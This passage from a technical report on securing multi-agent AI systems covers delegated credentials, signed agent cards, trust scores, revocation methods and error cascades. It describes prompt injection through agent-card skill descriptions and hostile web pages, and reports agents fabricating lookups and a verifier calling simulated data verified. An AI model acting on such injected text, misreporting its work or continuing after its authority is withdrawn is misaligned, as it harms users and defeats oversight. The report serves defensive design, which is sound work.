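*Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol to solve both problems. Before issuing a single-use credential, the protocol reserves the amount against a per-transaction limit and a total limit in a single step. The second payment agent would then find only €50 left. AWS's slow enactor lacked this kind of uninterruptible check, but the check requires every payment to go through a shared record of spending. *Provable Authority* also describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which a user's signed mandate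 includes a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the transaction, so changing the price afterwards invalidates the mandate.

The chain may also cross into another organisation, which might name its resources differently. South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent reply with a structured version of the limits as it understands them. If a project agent asks an accounting agent for spending data, the reply might specify read-only access to two columns of one dataset. The user or the project agent then approves this version. The method makes misunderstandings visible, but South and colleagues point out that the accounting agent's organisation still has to enforce the limits. If the project agent approves the version, one language model is checking another's translation.

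Real delegations often form a network instead of a single chain. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) shows that a shared agent can hold authority from several others at once. If the payment agent also works for Ana's neighbour, it has to use the right grant for each request, or it becomes a confused deputy.

### What a signed agent card proves

The travel agent has to find the payment agent before sending it anything. A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol that Google published in April 2025 and later donated to the Linux Foundation, uses an "agent card" for this. The card is a file at a fixed web address that lists the agent's skills, the address for sending it work, and how to log in.

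An attacker who can change the card can therefore redirect the work. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes two attacks that security researchers have identified. In one, a fake card is identical to a trusted one except for the address where work is sent. In the other, the card's skill descriptions contain instructions aimed at the language model that reads it.

Version 1.0 of A2A specifies how to sign a card. The publisher puts the card into a standard form, with fixed rules for spacing and the order of entries, so that the same content always produces the same bytes. It then signs those bytes with its private key. The travel agent puts the card it received into the same form and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. Changing even one character of the address makes the check fail.

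A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed this exact card. The travel agent still has to decide whether that key belongs to an organisation it wants to work with. The signature can include a link to the public key, so an attacker could sign a fake card with its own key and link to the matching public key. Signing also doesn't make the card's content true. An agent can sign a card that lists currency conversion as a strength even if it does it badly, and a dishonest publisher can sign a card containing malicious instructions.

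These checks are also optional. According to *Card Signing*, a page in the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, developers have to switch on signing and verification separately, so a signed card gives no protection if the travel agent never checks it.

When an A2A agent lacks permission in the middle of a task, it moves the task to a state called "authorization required" and explains what it needs. If its client is another agent, that agent can pass the request up the chain until it reaches Ana. Ghumare notes that entering this state doesn't by itself grant anything, and that an agent must not assume a credential it receives for one interruption also covers later messages. The credential should also be sent through a separate channel, because otherwise every agent along the chain could read it. A2A leaves payment authorisation to other protocols.

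### Narrowing a credential online or offline

The travel agent needs a way to turn its €500 credential into a €200 one. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) distinguishes an online approach, OAuth token exchange, from an offline one that uses credentials called macaroons and Biscuits.

In token exchange, the travel agent sends its token to an authorisation server and requests a narrower one for the payment agent. The server checks the request against its policy, then issues a new token or refuses. The server can keep a running total and a log of every grant. But it has to be available at every handoff, which makes it a common-mode connection. If it fails, no agent can delegate. The requests it receives also reveal a lot about what Ana's agents are doing.

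With a macaroon, the travel agent can add the limit by itself. Macaroons use a keyed hash $H$, a function that is easy to compute with the key but practically impossible to reverse. Ana's bank starts with a secret key $K$ and an identifier for the credential, then adds Ana's limit $c_1$ (at most €500). The travel agent adds its own limit $c_2$ (at most €200, Hotel Aurora only):

$$\sigma_0=H(K,\text{id}),\qquad \sigma_1=H(\sigma_0,c_1),\qquad \sigma_2=H(\sigma_1,c_2).$$

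The payment agent receives the identifier, both limits and $\sigma_2$. When it asks for a payment, the bank uses $K$ to recompute the sequence. If the result matches $\sigma_2$ and the payment meets both limits, the bank accepts it. The payment agent can add a third limit by computing $H(\sigma_2,c_3)$, but it can't remove the second limit without $\sigma_1$, which it can't work out from $\sigma_2$.

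Only someone who knows $K$ can check a macaroon, so the hotel would have to ask the bank to check it. Biscuits use public-key signatures, so anyone with the issuer's public key can check the credential.

Neither design forces the travel agent to narrow the credential. It still holds $\sigma_1$ and could pass on the full €500 by mistake, much as the coding assistant in Sotiropoulos's example leaked its GitHub token. Anyone who copies a basic macaroon can also use it, unless one of the limits ties it to a particular holder. The bank isn't involved when the travel agent narrows the credential, so it may not know how many versions exist, which makes them harder to withdraw.

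### Where the standards stand

Most of the parts in this chain already exist, and standards bodies are working out how agents should combine them. At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply OAuth and an existing scheme for identifying running software, without defining a new protocol. It is an informational draft by individuals, not an IETF standard. According to API Evangelist, a website about software interfaces, the draft includes token exchange and human approval, and advises against identifying agents by static API keys, which are fixed passwords for programs. Another draft, *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), however, argues that delegation between organisations puts existing methods under strain.

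The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also starting from existing standards. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked for comments in February and received more than 600 responses. On 27 October, NIST published ten design principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, minimal and temporary access, and a log of its actions that it can't alter. An agent's permissions should also be separate from its decisions about what to try. Prompts alone can't provide this separation, because the same model would then interpret the limit and choose the action.

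NIST acknowledges that current standards don't fully meet all ten principles. In November, it was still asking for comments on the scope of its project, on NCCoE's page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now have to use for AI.) According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, said that standards are normally much more mature when the agency begins this kind of work. A developer can therefore build a delegation chain today, but different companies' chains may not work together.

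### Trust earned from conduct

A grant shows what an agent may do, but not how well it does it. A system can estimate that from the agent's past results. In the beta reputation system, which Jøsang and Ismail introduced in 2002, an agent with $r$ good outcomes and $s$ bad ones has the score

$$\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}.$$

The formula starts from the assumption that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, updates it with each outcome, and averages the result. A new agent scores $1/2$. If the payment agent has made 18 correct payments and 2 wrong ones, it scores $19/22\approx0.86$. An agent with 5 correct payments and no wrong ones also scores 0.86, but on far less evidence, so a system should keep the counts as well as the score.

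The score treats all failures alike, so sending a receipt late counts as much as sending €500 to a thief. Rare failures may also be missing from the record. Suppose the payment agent makes a disastrous payment once in a thousand attempts. There is an 82% chance that its first 200 payments include no disaster, and if all 200 were correct, its score would be 0.995.

A long record also hides a sudden change, such as a bad software update. An agent with 198 good outcomes and 2 bad ones scores 0.985. If every payment then fails, the score falls below 0.8 only after 47 failures. One remedy is to give old outcomes less weight. If each new outcome reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 10%, the score of an agent with a long record of 99% success falls below 0.8 after two failures in a row. But a disaster then also loses weight quickly, falling to less than 1% of its original weight after 44 more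 outcomes.

Agents can also earn a good score on easy tasks. If the payment agent's 18 successes were purchases of €5 train tickets, they are weak evidence that it can handle a €500 booking in a foreign currency. Separate records for each kind of task would help, but every new kind of task would then start with no evidence. An agent with 1 good outcome and 9 bad ones scores 0.17, but it can return under a new name and score 0.5 as a newcomer. Giving newcomers a lower score removes the incentive to do this but also penalises honest ones. A better remedy is to link each agent's identity to a person or company that can't easily get a new one, which is one reason reputation depends on verified identity.

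Another problem is deciding which outcomes were good. In the payroll system, the researcher's 40-hour figure passed every test, so an automatic record would count it as a success. If agents rate one another, a silent fault can improve the reputation of the agent that caused it.

### Tying permissions to a trust score

*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such scores to decide continuously what an agent may do. It aims to resolve the "trust paradox" of Xu and colleagues, in which trust helps agents work together but also makes them easier to exploit.

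The system keeps five scores, called layers, for each agent: epistemic (whether its claims are reliable), behavioural (whether it cooperates), role (whether it keeps to its job), social (whether it is accountable to others) and institutional (whether it follows the governing rules). Each is a version of the beta score in which older evidence counts less and failures count more than successes. When failures count three times as much, an agent that passes 90% of its checks settles at a score of 0.75, and one that passes 30% settles at 0.13.

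The layers depend on one another. If an agent's claims are unreliable, its friendly behaviour shouldn't count for much. The effective trust in layer $\ell$ is therefore

$$\tilde T_\ell = T_\ell\prod_{k<\ell}\bigl(1-C_{\ell k}(1-T_k)\bigr),$$

where $T_\ell$ is the layer's own score and $C_{\ell k}$, between 0 and 1, sets how much it depends on an earlier layer $k$. The composite score is a weighted average that gives extra influence to low values:

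$$\Phi_p=\Bigl(\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\,\tilde T_\ell^{\,p}\Bigr)^{1/p},\qquad p<0.$$

The weights $\alpha_\ell$ add up to 1 and shift towards the layers that have caused the most harm recently. An agent may take an action only if its composite score reaches the action's threshold and its score on each required layer reaches that layer's threshold. The system repeats this check at every step.

Suppose an agent scores 0.3 on the epistemic layer and 0.8 on each of the other four, for a plain average of 0.70. If those four layers depend only on the epistemic one, with $C=0.5$, each has an effective trust of $0.8\times(1-0.5\times0.7)=0.52$. With equal weights and $p=-6$, the composite score is 0.38. For an action with a threshold of 0.55, the agent would be allowed to proceed under the plain average but not under the composite score.

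Nipu and colleagues prove a weakest-link limit on the composite score:

$$\Phi_p\le\kappa\,\min_\ell\tilde T_\ell,\qquad \kappa=\bigl(\min_\ell\alpha_\ell\bigr)^{1/p}.$$

In the example, $\kappa$ is about 1.31, so the composite can't exceed 0.39 however well the agent does in the other layers. The composite converges to the weakest layer's score only as $p$ approaches minus infinity. With $p=-1$ and equal weights, $\kappa$ is 5, so the limit would be 1.5, which rules out no possible score.

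The proof holds only if every layer has a check that gives noisy but useful evidence, as Nipu and colleagues assume. Obtaining that evidence is the hard part. If no check detects that the researcher's source is out of date, the researcher's epistemic score stays high and the system lets it continue.

Nipu and colleagues simulated one agent without a language model, using random draws to decide whether it passed each check. After 80 steps, the agent's epistemic reliability fell to 0.3 while its behaviour stayed agreeable. Over 400 repetitions, the system withdrew the high-risk permission after 3.1 steps on average. They also checked part of their theorem on 20,000 random sets of scores and found no violations, which confirms the mathematics but is not evidence about real agents.

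The quick withdrawal is less impressive than it looks, because the healthy agent's composite score must already have been around 0.6 to fall below 0.55 so soon. With the settings Nipu and colleagues used, three steps would typically lower the epistemic score only from about 0.75 to 0.68, and that layer alone can't lower the composite by a larger proportion. An honest agent that close to the threshold would probably lose its permissions by chance now and then, but they don't report how often this happened. They also describe how the system could issue permissions through A2A and similar protocols, but didn't build or test this.

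The rule for permitting an action has no explicit term for whether Ana, or anyone else, has authorised it. Even a payment agent with a score of 0.99 has no right to charge her card unless she has given it permission, directly or through the travel agent. A safer design would require both a valid delegation chain and a sufficient score.

### A permitted payment for the wrong week

Suppose the travel agent misreads Ana's dates and tells the payment agent to book Hotel Aurora for the following week, at €180. The signature on the hotel's agent card is valid, the amount is within both limits, and the payment agent has an excellent record, so the payment passes all three checks. If the system counts completed payments as good outcomes, the mistake also raises the payment agent's score.

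The evidence requirement in Ana's grant can stop the payment, as long as the software compares the hotel's offer with Ana's original request. If it compares the offer with the travel agent's summary of that request, the dates match and the payment goes through.

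## How can trust be withdrawn once it has been given?

Suppose Ana notices the wrong dates soon after the travel agent has ordered the payment for Hotel Aurora. She can withdraw both agents' permission to spend any more of her money. She can also try to stop work already under way, such as the order in the payment agent's queue. If a calendar agent has read the travel agent's summary, she can have that agent stop relying on it, so that it no longer plans her meetings around the wrong week.

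Withdrawing one of these doesn't withdraw the others. If Ana decides to book by phone instead, the agents should lose their permission, but the flight times they found are as reliable as before. If the travel agent misread one date, Ana might retract only that date and whatever depends on it, and let the agent keep its permission.

| What Ana withdraws | Reasonable triggers | Who may decide | Harm from a mistaken withdrawal |
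|---|---|---|---|
| Permission for future actions | The task ends, the agent breaks a limit, or someone steals its key | Whoever gave the grant, or someone above them in the delegation chain | Honest work stops |
| Work under way | The permission behind it has gone, and the work would have lasting effects | The same people, with the cooperation of the services that hold the work | A half-finished job, such as a flight without a hotel |
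| Belief in a claim | Better evidence contradicts the claim, or its source turns out to be unreliable | Someone who can check the evidence | Agents discard true information |

### False alarms and false revocations

Automatic triggers are fast, but most of their alarms may be false. Suppose one session in a thousand involves a hijacked agent, and a monitor catches 99% of these but raises an alarm in 1% of normal sessions. In 100,000 sessions, it flags 99 sessions with a hijacked agent and 999 normal ones, so about ten alarms in eleven are false. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes a test in which a legitimate agent used a decoy credential, although it already held the right key, and lost its access.

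An attacker can also misuse revocation, for instance to remove the agent that scans files before an upload. A request to withdraw a grant therefore needs as much checking as the grant itself. In VERA, Liu and colleagues require a signature from the organisation that gave the grant, and their software rejected all 500 revocations signed by someone else. Requiring a signature doesn't help if an attacker controls the agent or organisation that gave the grant, which is one reason to let someone higher in the chain overrule it.

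With so many false alarms, the first response should be easy to undo. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, separate the authority an agent has received, $D$, from the authority it may exercise at time $t$, $E(t)$, with

$$E(t)\subseteq D.$$

A report of trouble can shrink $E(t)$ without changing $D$ or the agent's credential. If the trouble passes, $E(t)$ can grow again, but never beyond $D$.

Suppose a monitor reports that the travel agent has read a web page with hidden instructions. The payment agent has a valid credential and has done nothing wrong, but it takes instructions from the travel agent. A policy service outside both agents could then let the payment agent look up prices but not pay. Restrictions can also apply up the chain. If the payment agent reads the hostile page instead, the service reassesses the travel agent's actions that depend on the payment agent and leaves its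 unrelated jobs alone. After a more serious report, the service can put the affected branch into a "jail" mode that permits only a short list of harmless actions.

If a required report on an agent's condition is missing or out of date, Agent-ZTA denies the request. This avoids assuming that an agent without a current report is healthy, but it also lets anyone who can delay the reports stop honest work. Khan and Syed work through example decisions but report no measurements. Their model relies on other software to detect problems, and it applies only to new requests, so a payment already in progress continues.

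### The 450 actions after a withdrawal

Suppose an agent acts once every two seconds, its credential lasts 15 minutes, and nobody checks whether the credential is still in force until it expires. If Ana withdraws it just after it was issued, the agent can still carry out

$$\frac{15\times60}{2}=450$$

actions. If she withdraws it at a random moment in the 15 minutes, the average is 225.

A credential that expires after one minute would lower the maximum to 30, but the issuer would have to renew it 15 times as often. *SoK* (2024), a review of digital identity systems, notes that expiry can't revoke a credential immediately and that very short lifetimes overburden issuers.

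Alternatively, a service can ask the issuer before each action whether the credential is still in force. *Provable Authority* points out that a valid signature and expiry date show only that someone issued the credential and that nobody has altered it. It calls for either a live check or a recent signed statement of the credential's status, with a maximum age that depends on the risk. A hotel search could rely on an older statement than a payment could. If services make a live check before every action, the only actions that can go ahead after a withdrawal are those that passed the check just before it. One version of ARGUS makes such a check immediately before an upload. But if the issuer goes offline, each service must either refuse everyone or accept credentials that Ana may have withdrawn.

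### Credentials that lapse when the parent stops

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes a way to withdraw credentials without contacting an issuer. The parent, the agent that delegated the work, signs a short message called a heartbeat every 10 seconds and sends it to its children. Each child has to include a recent heartbeat and its own signature whenever it logs in to a service. The service already has the parent's public key, so it can check the signatures itself, and it can use its own clock to reject a heartbeat that is too old.

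An operator can cut off all the children by stopping the parent. This works even if no message reaches the children and they don't cooperate. With a maximum age of 30 seconds and an interval of 10, the children lose access within 40 seconds, plus any clock error. The agent that acts every two seconds could take at most 20 more actions in those 40 seconds.

Deochake tested this with five agents running on GPT-4o-mini. After the orchestrator was killed, agents with ordinary one-hour tokens made another 175 tool calls during the 44.7-second comparison. Agents with heartbeats made 48 in 11.9 seconds and then none. Both groups made about four calls a second, so heartbeats limited only how long the calls continued. At that rate, the ordinary tokens would have allowed about 14,000 calls before they expired. In another test, an agent told to ignore all authentication errors kept trying after the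 withdrawal, but the services refused all ten attempts.

The headline 90-fold improvement compares 40 seconds with an hour. Compared with the five-minute certificates that some systems already use, the improvement is 7.5-fold.

Heartbeats also cause false revocations. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats were lost at random, services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. A real outage can be much worse, because a broken connection stops every heartbeat at once. The services can't distinguish this from a deliberate withdrawal of trust, so honest agents lose access too.

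A thief with the parent's signing key can produce heartbeats indefinitely. Someone then has to tell every service to stop accepting the key, which requires the network connection that heartbeats were meant to make unnecessary. A parent can stop sending heartbeats to a single child to cut it off, but in the published design all the children receive the same heartbeat, so the excluded child could get one from a sibling.

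A heartbeat shows only that the parent is running, and a hijacked orchestrator may keep running normally, so someone still has to notice the problem and stop it. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) sends heartbeats the other way, from an agent to a server that monitors it, because a failed agent may be unable to report its own failure. The server marks the agent as unreachable after 2.5 intervals of silence, which allows for one lost message. The protocol deals separately with agents that keep reporting while they are hung or controlled by an attacker.

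### Counting actions instead of seconds

Parakhin's *The Bureaucracy of Speed* compares revocation to cache coherence, a problem in processor design. Each part of a processor keeps its own copies of values from memory in a cache, and when one part changes a value, the other parts' copies are out of date. Similarly, a credential is a copy of a permission, and it is out of date once the permission is withdrawn.

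Parakhin simulated four methods from processor design. Three limit how long an agent can use an old copy, and the fourth limits how many actions it can take before it has to ask for a new credential. The table shows the average number of unauthorised actions in each simulation.

| Method | One very fast agent | Ten slow agents in a delegation chain | Agents that suddenly misbehave |
|---|---|---|---|
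| Notify all agents immediately | 500 | 14.9 | 108 |
| Wait for expiry | 6,000 | 29.9 | 2,950.8 |
| Check at intervals | 2,400 | 35.3 | 10.8 |
| Limit the number of actions | 50 | 32.3 | 16.0 |

The agent performs 100 actions per time step, so the first column shows 500 actions for a notice that takes 5 steps and 6,000 for an expiry time of 60 steps. The fourth method allows 50 actions because Parakhin set that limit. An agent ten times as fast would reach the limit sooner but couldn't exceed it.

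With the slow agents, however, limiting the number of actions did slightly worse than waiting for expiry. In the last simulation, expiry looks especially bad because the credentials lasted 3,000 steps and the simulation only 300, so none expired. The simulations illustrate the formulas well, but they aren't evidence about how often real agents keep acting after trust is withdrawn.

A credential that limits the number of actions also needs an expiry time. Otherwise, a payment agent that makes one payment an hour could keep a 50-action credential for two days. The limit applies to each credential separately, so ten agents with 50 actions each can take 500 in total. A single bad payment can do more harm than 49 searches, so dangerous actions need a much lower limit. The bank or another outside service should keep the count, since a hijacked agent could ignore its own.

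For the agent that acts every two seconds, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Most actions after a withdrawal | What has to keep working |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute expiry | 450 | The issuer, every 15 minutes |
| 1-minute expiry | 30 | The issuer, every minute |
| Check before every action | About 1 | The issuer, at every action |
| Heartbeat every 10 seconds, valid for 30 | 20 | The parent, its connection to the children, and the clocks |
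| Limit of 50 actions | 50 | The counter, and the issuer after every 50 actions |

### When two agents authorise the same specialist

Once a withdrawal takes effect, someone has to decide which agents it covers. Suppose a company authorises a scheduling agent and a billing agent to look up customer addresses. Both authorise the same records specialist to do this, and the specialist authorises a mail agent. The company then withdraws the scheduling agent's authorisation of the specialist.

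A simple system cuts off everything downstream of the withdrawn grant, which removes the specialist and the mail agent. Billing then stops unnecessarily, because the billing agent's grant is still valid. This method works for a tree, where each agent has one source of authority, but it removes too much when agents have several.

Liu and colleagues designed VERA to withdraw authority only from agents that have no other valid source. Let $G$ be the network of grants for one permission, and let $\mathrm{reach}(G)$ be the set of agents that can trace their authority back to the company through valid grants. If the company withdraws grant $e$, the agents that lose the permission are

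$$T(e)=\mathrm{reach}(G)\setminus\mathrm{reach}(G\setminus\{e\}),$$

which means those that had a valid route before the withdrawal and have none after it. The specialist still has a route through the billing agent, and the mail agent has one through the specialist. $T(e)$ is therefore empty, and both keep working.

Suppose the company withdraws both agents' grants to the specialist at once. If a system calculates the effect of each withdrawal separately and then combines the results, it removes no agents, because each calculation assumes that the other grant is still there. When the two withdrawals are calculated together, no route remains, so the specialist and the mail agent both lose the permission. In random networks, combining separate calculations missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sampled cases.

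Withdrawal can also reach too few agents if an organisation withdraws grants only within its own records. If the mail agent belongs to another company, it can keep its authority after losing the only source of it. Liu and colleagues replayed 1,960 withdrawals in workflows built with LangGraph. In 320 selected cases, a shared agent had another valid source, and VERA preserved its authority in all of them, while cutting everything downstream preserved it in none. In all 880 cases where a withdrawal should have crossed an organisation's boundary, stopping at the boundary missed at least one agent.

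These perfect scores mostly confirm that the software implements VERA's rule, since that rule also determined which answers counted as correct. Liu and colleagues extracted 47 workflow graphs from the code of 28 LangGraph applications, and 31 of the graphs had at least one component with several parents. The graphs show the flow of control, not grants of authority, but they suggest that the problem of shared specialists isn't rare.

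VERA assumes that any one valid source is enough. If the specialist needed approval from both agents, the rule would have to change so that withdrawing either grant stopped it. The reason for a withdrawal matters too. If the scheduling agent no longer needs the specialist, the billing work should continue, but if someone has stolen the specialist's key, the company should withdraw all of the specialist's authority, however many valid sources it has. VERA also doesn't deliver the revocations, so it needs a method such as online checks to make them take effect in time.

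### Work that has already left the agent

Stopping an agent and revoking its credential don't cancel the messages it has already sent. Suppose Hotel Aurora is holding a room for Ana, and her travel agent's message asking to confirm it is waiting in a queue at the booking company. Ana cancels the task and receives an acknowledgement. Her bank revokes the agent's token, and the agent's program exits. The booking company can still process the message and turn the hold into a booking.

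Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a protocol for this situation. It has four main steps.

1. A central ledger retires Ana's grant. From then on, no agent can use the grant to create new permissions. The ledger also fixes the list of services and messages that the protocol must account for.
2. Each service that can produce a lasting effect, such as charging the card, sets up a "fence". It then rejects any later request that relies on the retired grant.
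3. Each service accounts for the messages, reservations and prepared actions it already holds. It can close them, prove with a receipt that it accepted them before its fence, or move them to another valid grant that covers exactly the same operation.
4. A verifier matches every message between services with one outcome: accepted, rejected or expired.

The fourth step is necessary because two services can correctly report that their queues are empty while a message is travelling between them. The third step lets shared work continue, as in VERA, but only after an explicit change of grant. If Ana's partner has separately authorised the same booking, the service can let it go ahead only after moving it from Ana's grant to the partner's.

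The verifier then returns one of three verdicts: the old grant can no longer cause anything new, it still can, or there isn't enough evidence to tell. A timeout never counts as success. If the hotel's system can't set up a fence or list its outstanding work, the verifier can't return the first verdict for the withdrawal as a whole.

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol with a local program that sent no requests to real services. When they only cancelled the task, an action the agent had already scheduled still went through. It also went through when the ledger had retired the grant but the receiving service had no fence. With the fence in place, the service rejected the action. The tests cover 17 prepared cases, so they support the protocol's logic but provide little evidence of how well it would work with dozens of companies, most of which would have to add the fences themselves.

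If the hotel accepted the booking before it began rejecting requests made under the withdrawn grant, the booking stands. Cancelling it is a new action, which the travel agent no longer has the authority to take for Ana. She might therefore give an agent a new grant that lets it cancel this booking and receive the refund, but not buy anything.

Restoring an agent from a backup can also accidentally undo a withdrawal. Suppose the payment agent has spent €180 of a €200 limit when an operator restores yesterday's copy, which shows the full €200 as unspent. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) treats the restored copy as a new agent, even if its code is identical. The copy gets a new identity and needs a new decision about its authority, while an outside ledger keeps the record of what its predecessor spent. The same ledger blocks an agent that was offline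 during a withdrawal the next time it tries an action that requires permission.

### Retracting what an agent has said

None of these methods changes the information other agents already rely on, so the coder in the payroll system would keep using the 40-hour threshold after the researcher had lost every permission. Parakhin similarly points out that an agent which has read 50 customer records still has their contents after it loses access to them.

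Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a method for withdrawing beliefs. The program records each belief with its reasons. A reason can combine several other beliefs, all of which must hold, and a belief stands as long as it has at least one valid reason. When a belief loses its last valid reason, the program retracts it, then checks every belief that relied on it.

| Belief | Recorded reason |
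|---|---|
| A. The labour office page is current | The researcher's assumption |
| B. Overtime starts after 40 hours | The page gives that figure, and A |
| C. The overtime function is correct | The function matches B and passes the tests |
| D. Public holidays don't count towards the 40 hours | The payroll manager's decision |

If the researcher learns that the page is out of date, the program retracts A, then B, then C. It keeps D because the manager's decision doesn't depend on the page. If the company's lawyer had separately confirmed 40 hours, the program would keep B for that second reason, just as the records specialist keeps its authority through the billing agent. Retracting B means only that the agents no longer have a good reason to believe the 40-hour figure, which may still be correct.

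A reason must not depend on the belief it supports. Suppose the coder writes "overtime starts after 40 hours" in a comment, and the researcher later cites the comment as confirmation. The figure now seems to have two sources, but the comment came from the figure. Doyle's program requires each chain of reasons to start outside such a loop, so the figure and the comment can't support each other once the page is gone.

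Doyle's reasons can also depend on the absence of a belief. The researcher could record that overtime starts after 40 hours because the page gives that figure and no newer rule is known. If another agent then finds a newer rule, the program retracts the figure, even though the page hasn't changed.

Agents that work in free text don't keep such records. A report may combine the threshold with ten other facts in one paragraph, and ordinary software can't tell which sentences depend on it. Asking the agent what influenced it is also unreliable, since the agent in Check Point's experiment never mentioned the teammates who had. A follow-up message such as "ignore the 40-hour figure" leaves the figure in the agent's context and doesn't change the code, tests and summaries that already contain it.

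A practical system can record reasons at the level of whole messages. Each important claim gets an identifier and a source, and each output lists the messages the agent had read. When the company retracts a claim, the software can find every output that might depend on it, stop other agents from using those outputs, and have agents with cleared contexts redo them. But if an agent has read everything in the shared context, its outputs will appear to depend on all of it, so this usually discards good work too. If agents instead report which claims they used, less good work is lost, but the reports may omit a claim that mattered.

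Even with complete records, the company can't undo everything. It can correct the overtime function and send the staff their missing pay, but the pay will still be late. If an agent has told a supplier what each employee earns, the company can ask the supplier to delete the message, but anyone who has read it may remember the figures.

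## Which designs contain a cascade, and what do they cost?

Once several agents have built on a wrong figure, someone has to find and redo all of that work, and some of the harm may be permanent. It is better to contain the error by stopping it before many other agents rely on it. A designer can try this while a message is in transit, at the boundary between groups of agents, or when agents pool their answers. Every one of these controls uses tokens, takes time or loses work, and some create new faults.

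### Where a control could have stopped the error

Wang, Wen and colleagues traced the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). Most of the runs came from Magentic-One or from teams in which a manager agent assembles experts. For each run, they recorded where the first fault entered, how it spread, whether anything contradicted it, and what the agents did about it.

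The faults typically entered about a fifth of the way through a run. They then went through a median of five recorded hops before the failure showed, where a hop is any reuse of the wrong information, even within one agent. In 42% of runs the fault was a bad decision by an agent that had adequate information, and in 26% it was a fabrication, such as a claimed lookup that never happened. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a separate study of a planner, an executor and a critic with a similar result. In that study, a flawed plan in the first step was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected few of the errors they received.

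In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 of those runs. In 41, an agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged the problem but carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

Detecting a problem didn't help much either. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded in 34, usually with a retry or a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the wrong information. Typically, the orchestrator detected a loop and changed the next action but kept the information that had caused the loop, so the loop came back in another form.

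These figures cover only failed runs, so they can't show how often agents ignore evidence in general. Any runs in which agents noticed a contradiction and fixed the error probably succeeded, which would have kept them out of the sample. A language model annotated the runs, and no human checked its labels. In the 88 runs where a comparison was possible, the model placed the fault within one step of an earlier human label 59% of the time, though the model and the human annotators were answering slightly different questions.

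Wang and colleagues also used the model to assess which controls could have detected each error and reached the information it had affected. An independent judge that reads the unused evidence met both conditions in 74% of runs, a precise task statement fixed at the start in 67%, a fresh check of beliefs against the outside world in 43%, and human review in 33%. Nobody reran the agents with these controls in place, so the percentages are upper limits on what each control might have prevented.

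### Finding the agent and the step

After a failure, engineers want to know which agent to fix. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset for testing whether software can identify that agent. It contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, with human labels for the responsible agent and for the decisive step, meaning the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. The best method tested identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%.

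Results have improved since then. With Claude Opus 5, *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports finding the right agent in 71.2% of cases and the right step in 55.2% on runs by automatically assembled teams. On the longer Magentic-One runs, the figures are 63.8% and 29.3%. Much of the progress seems to come from better models, since Opus 5 found the right step in 25.9% of Magentic-One cases just by going through the logs step by step.

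Part of any such score may come from guesswork. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that the position of the labelled step is the main confounder, and reports scores as a gain over a baseline that uses position alone. If the label is on the second step in 45% of logs, a program that always picks step two scores 45% without using the logs' contents, so a method that scores 55% adds only 10 points.

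The labels can be misleading. Wang and colleagues searched the raw logs and found that in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter had rejected a request, which crashed the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The dataset's labels attribute 21 of those 25 failures to an agent other than the orchestrator, so a tracing method can score well on these runs by identifying the wrong component.

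A newer dataset, Who&When Pro, avoids the problem of uncertain causes. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's creators planted one error in each of many successful runs and kept a run only if it then failed. This gave them 12,326 failures with known causes. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tests only on the multi-agent runs, because tracing methods already score close to the maximum on the single-agent ones. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, and real failures can have more than one cause. Wang and colleagues found a second, independent fault that also contributed in 34 of their 95 runs.

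### Checking claims before they arrive

Tracing a fault helps engineers improve the next run, but it comes too late for the current one. Xie and colleagues built a software layer that checks messages before other agents receive them. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed.

- If the confirmed claims imply the new one, the layer labels it green and passes it on.
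- If they contradict it, the layer labels it red, holds back the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it.
- If they do neither, the claim is yellow, and its treatment depends on the mode.

In "Speed" mode, the layer tags yellow claims as uncertain and passes them on. In "Balanced" mode, it checks those from influential agents, such as a hub. In "Strict" mode, it checks them all, using a store of reference facts and a language model. A sender gets only a limited number of rewrites. After that, the layer removes any claims that are still red and passes on unresolved yellow ones with a warning, so the team doesn't get stuck.

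If the payroll system's record contains the current threshold of 38 hours, the researcher's claim of 40 is red and never reaches the coder. If the record has no threshold, the claim is yellow. Speed mode would deliver it with a tag, which the coder might ignore, while Strict mode would look it up. But if the reference store is out of date too, Strict mode would confirm 40 and then block any agent that reported 38.

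Xie and colleagues planted false claims in three frameworks and compared the layer with three other defences. The token and time figures are averages over runs that produced a usable product without the false claim.

| Defence | Free of the false claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
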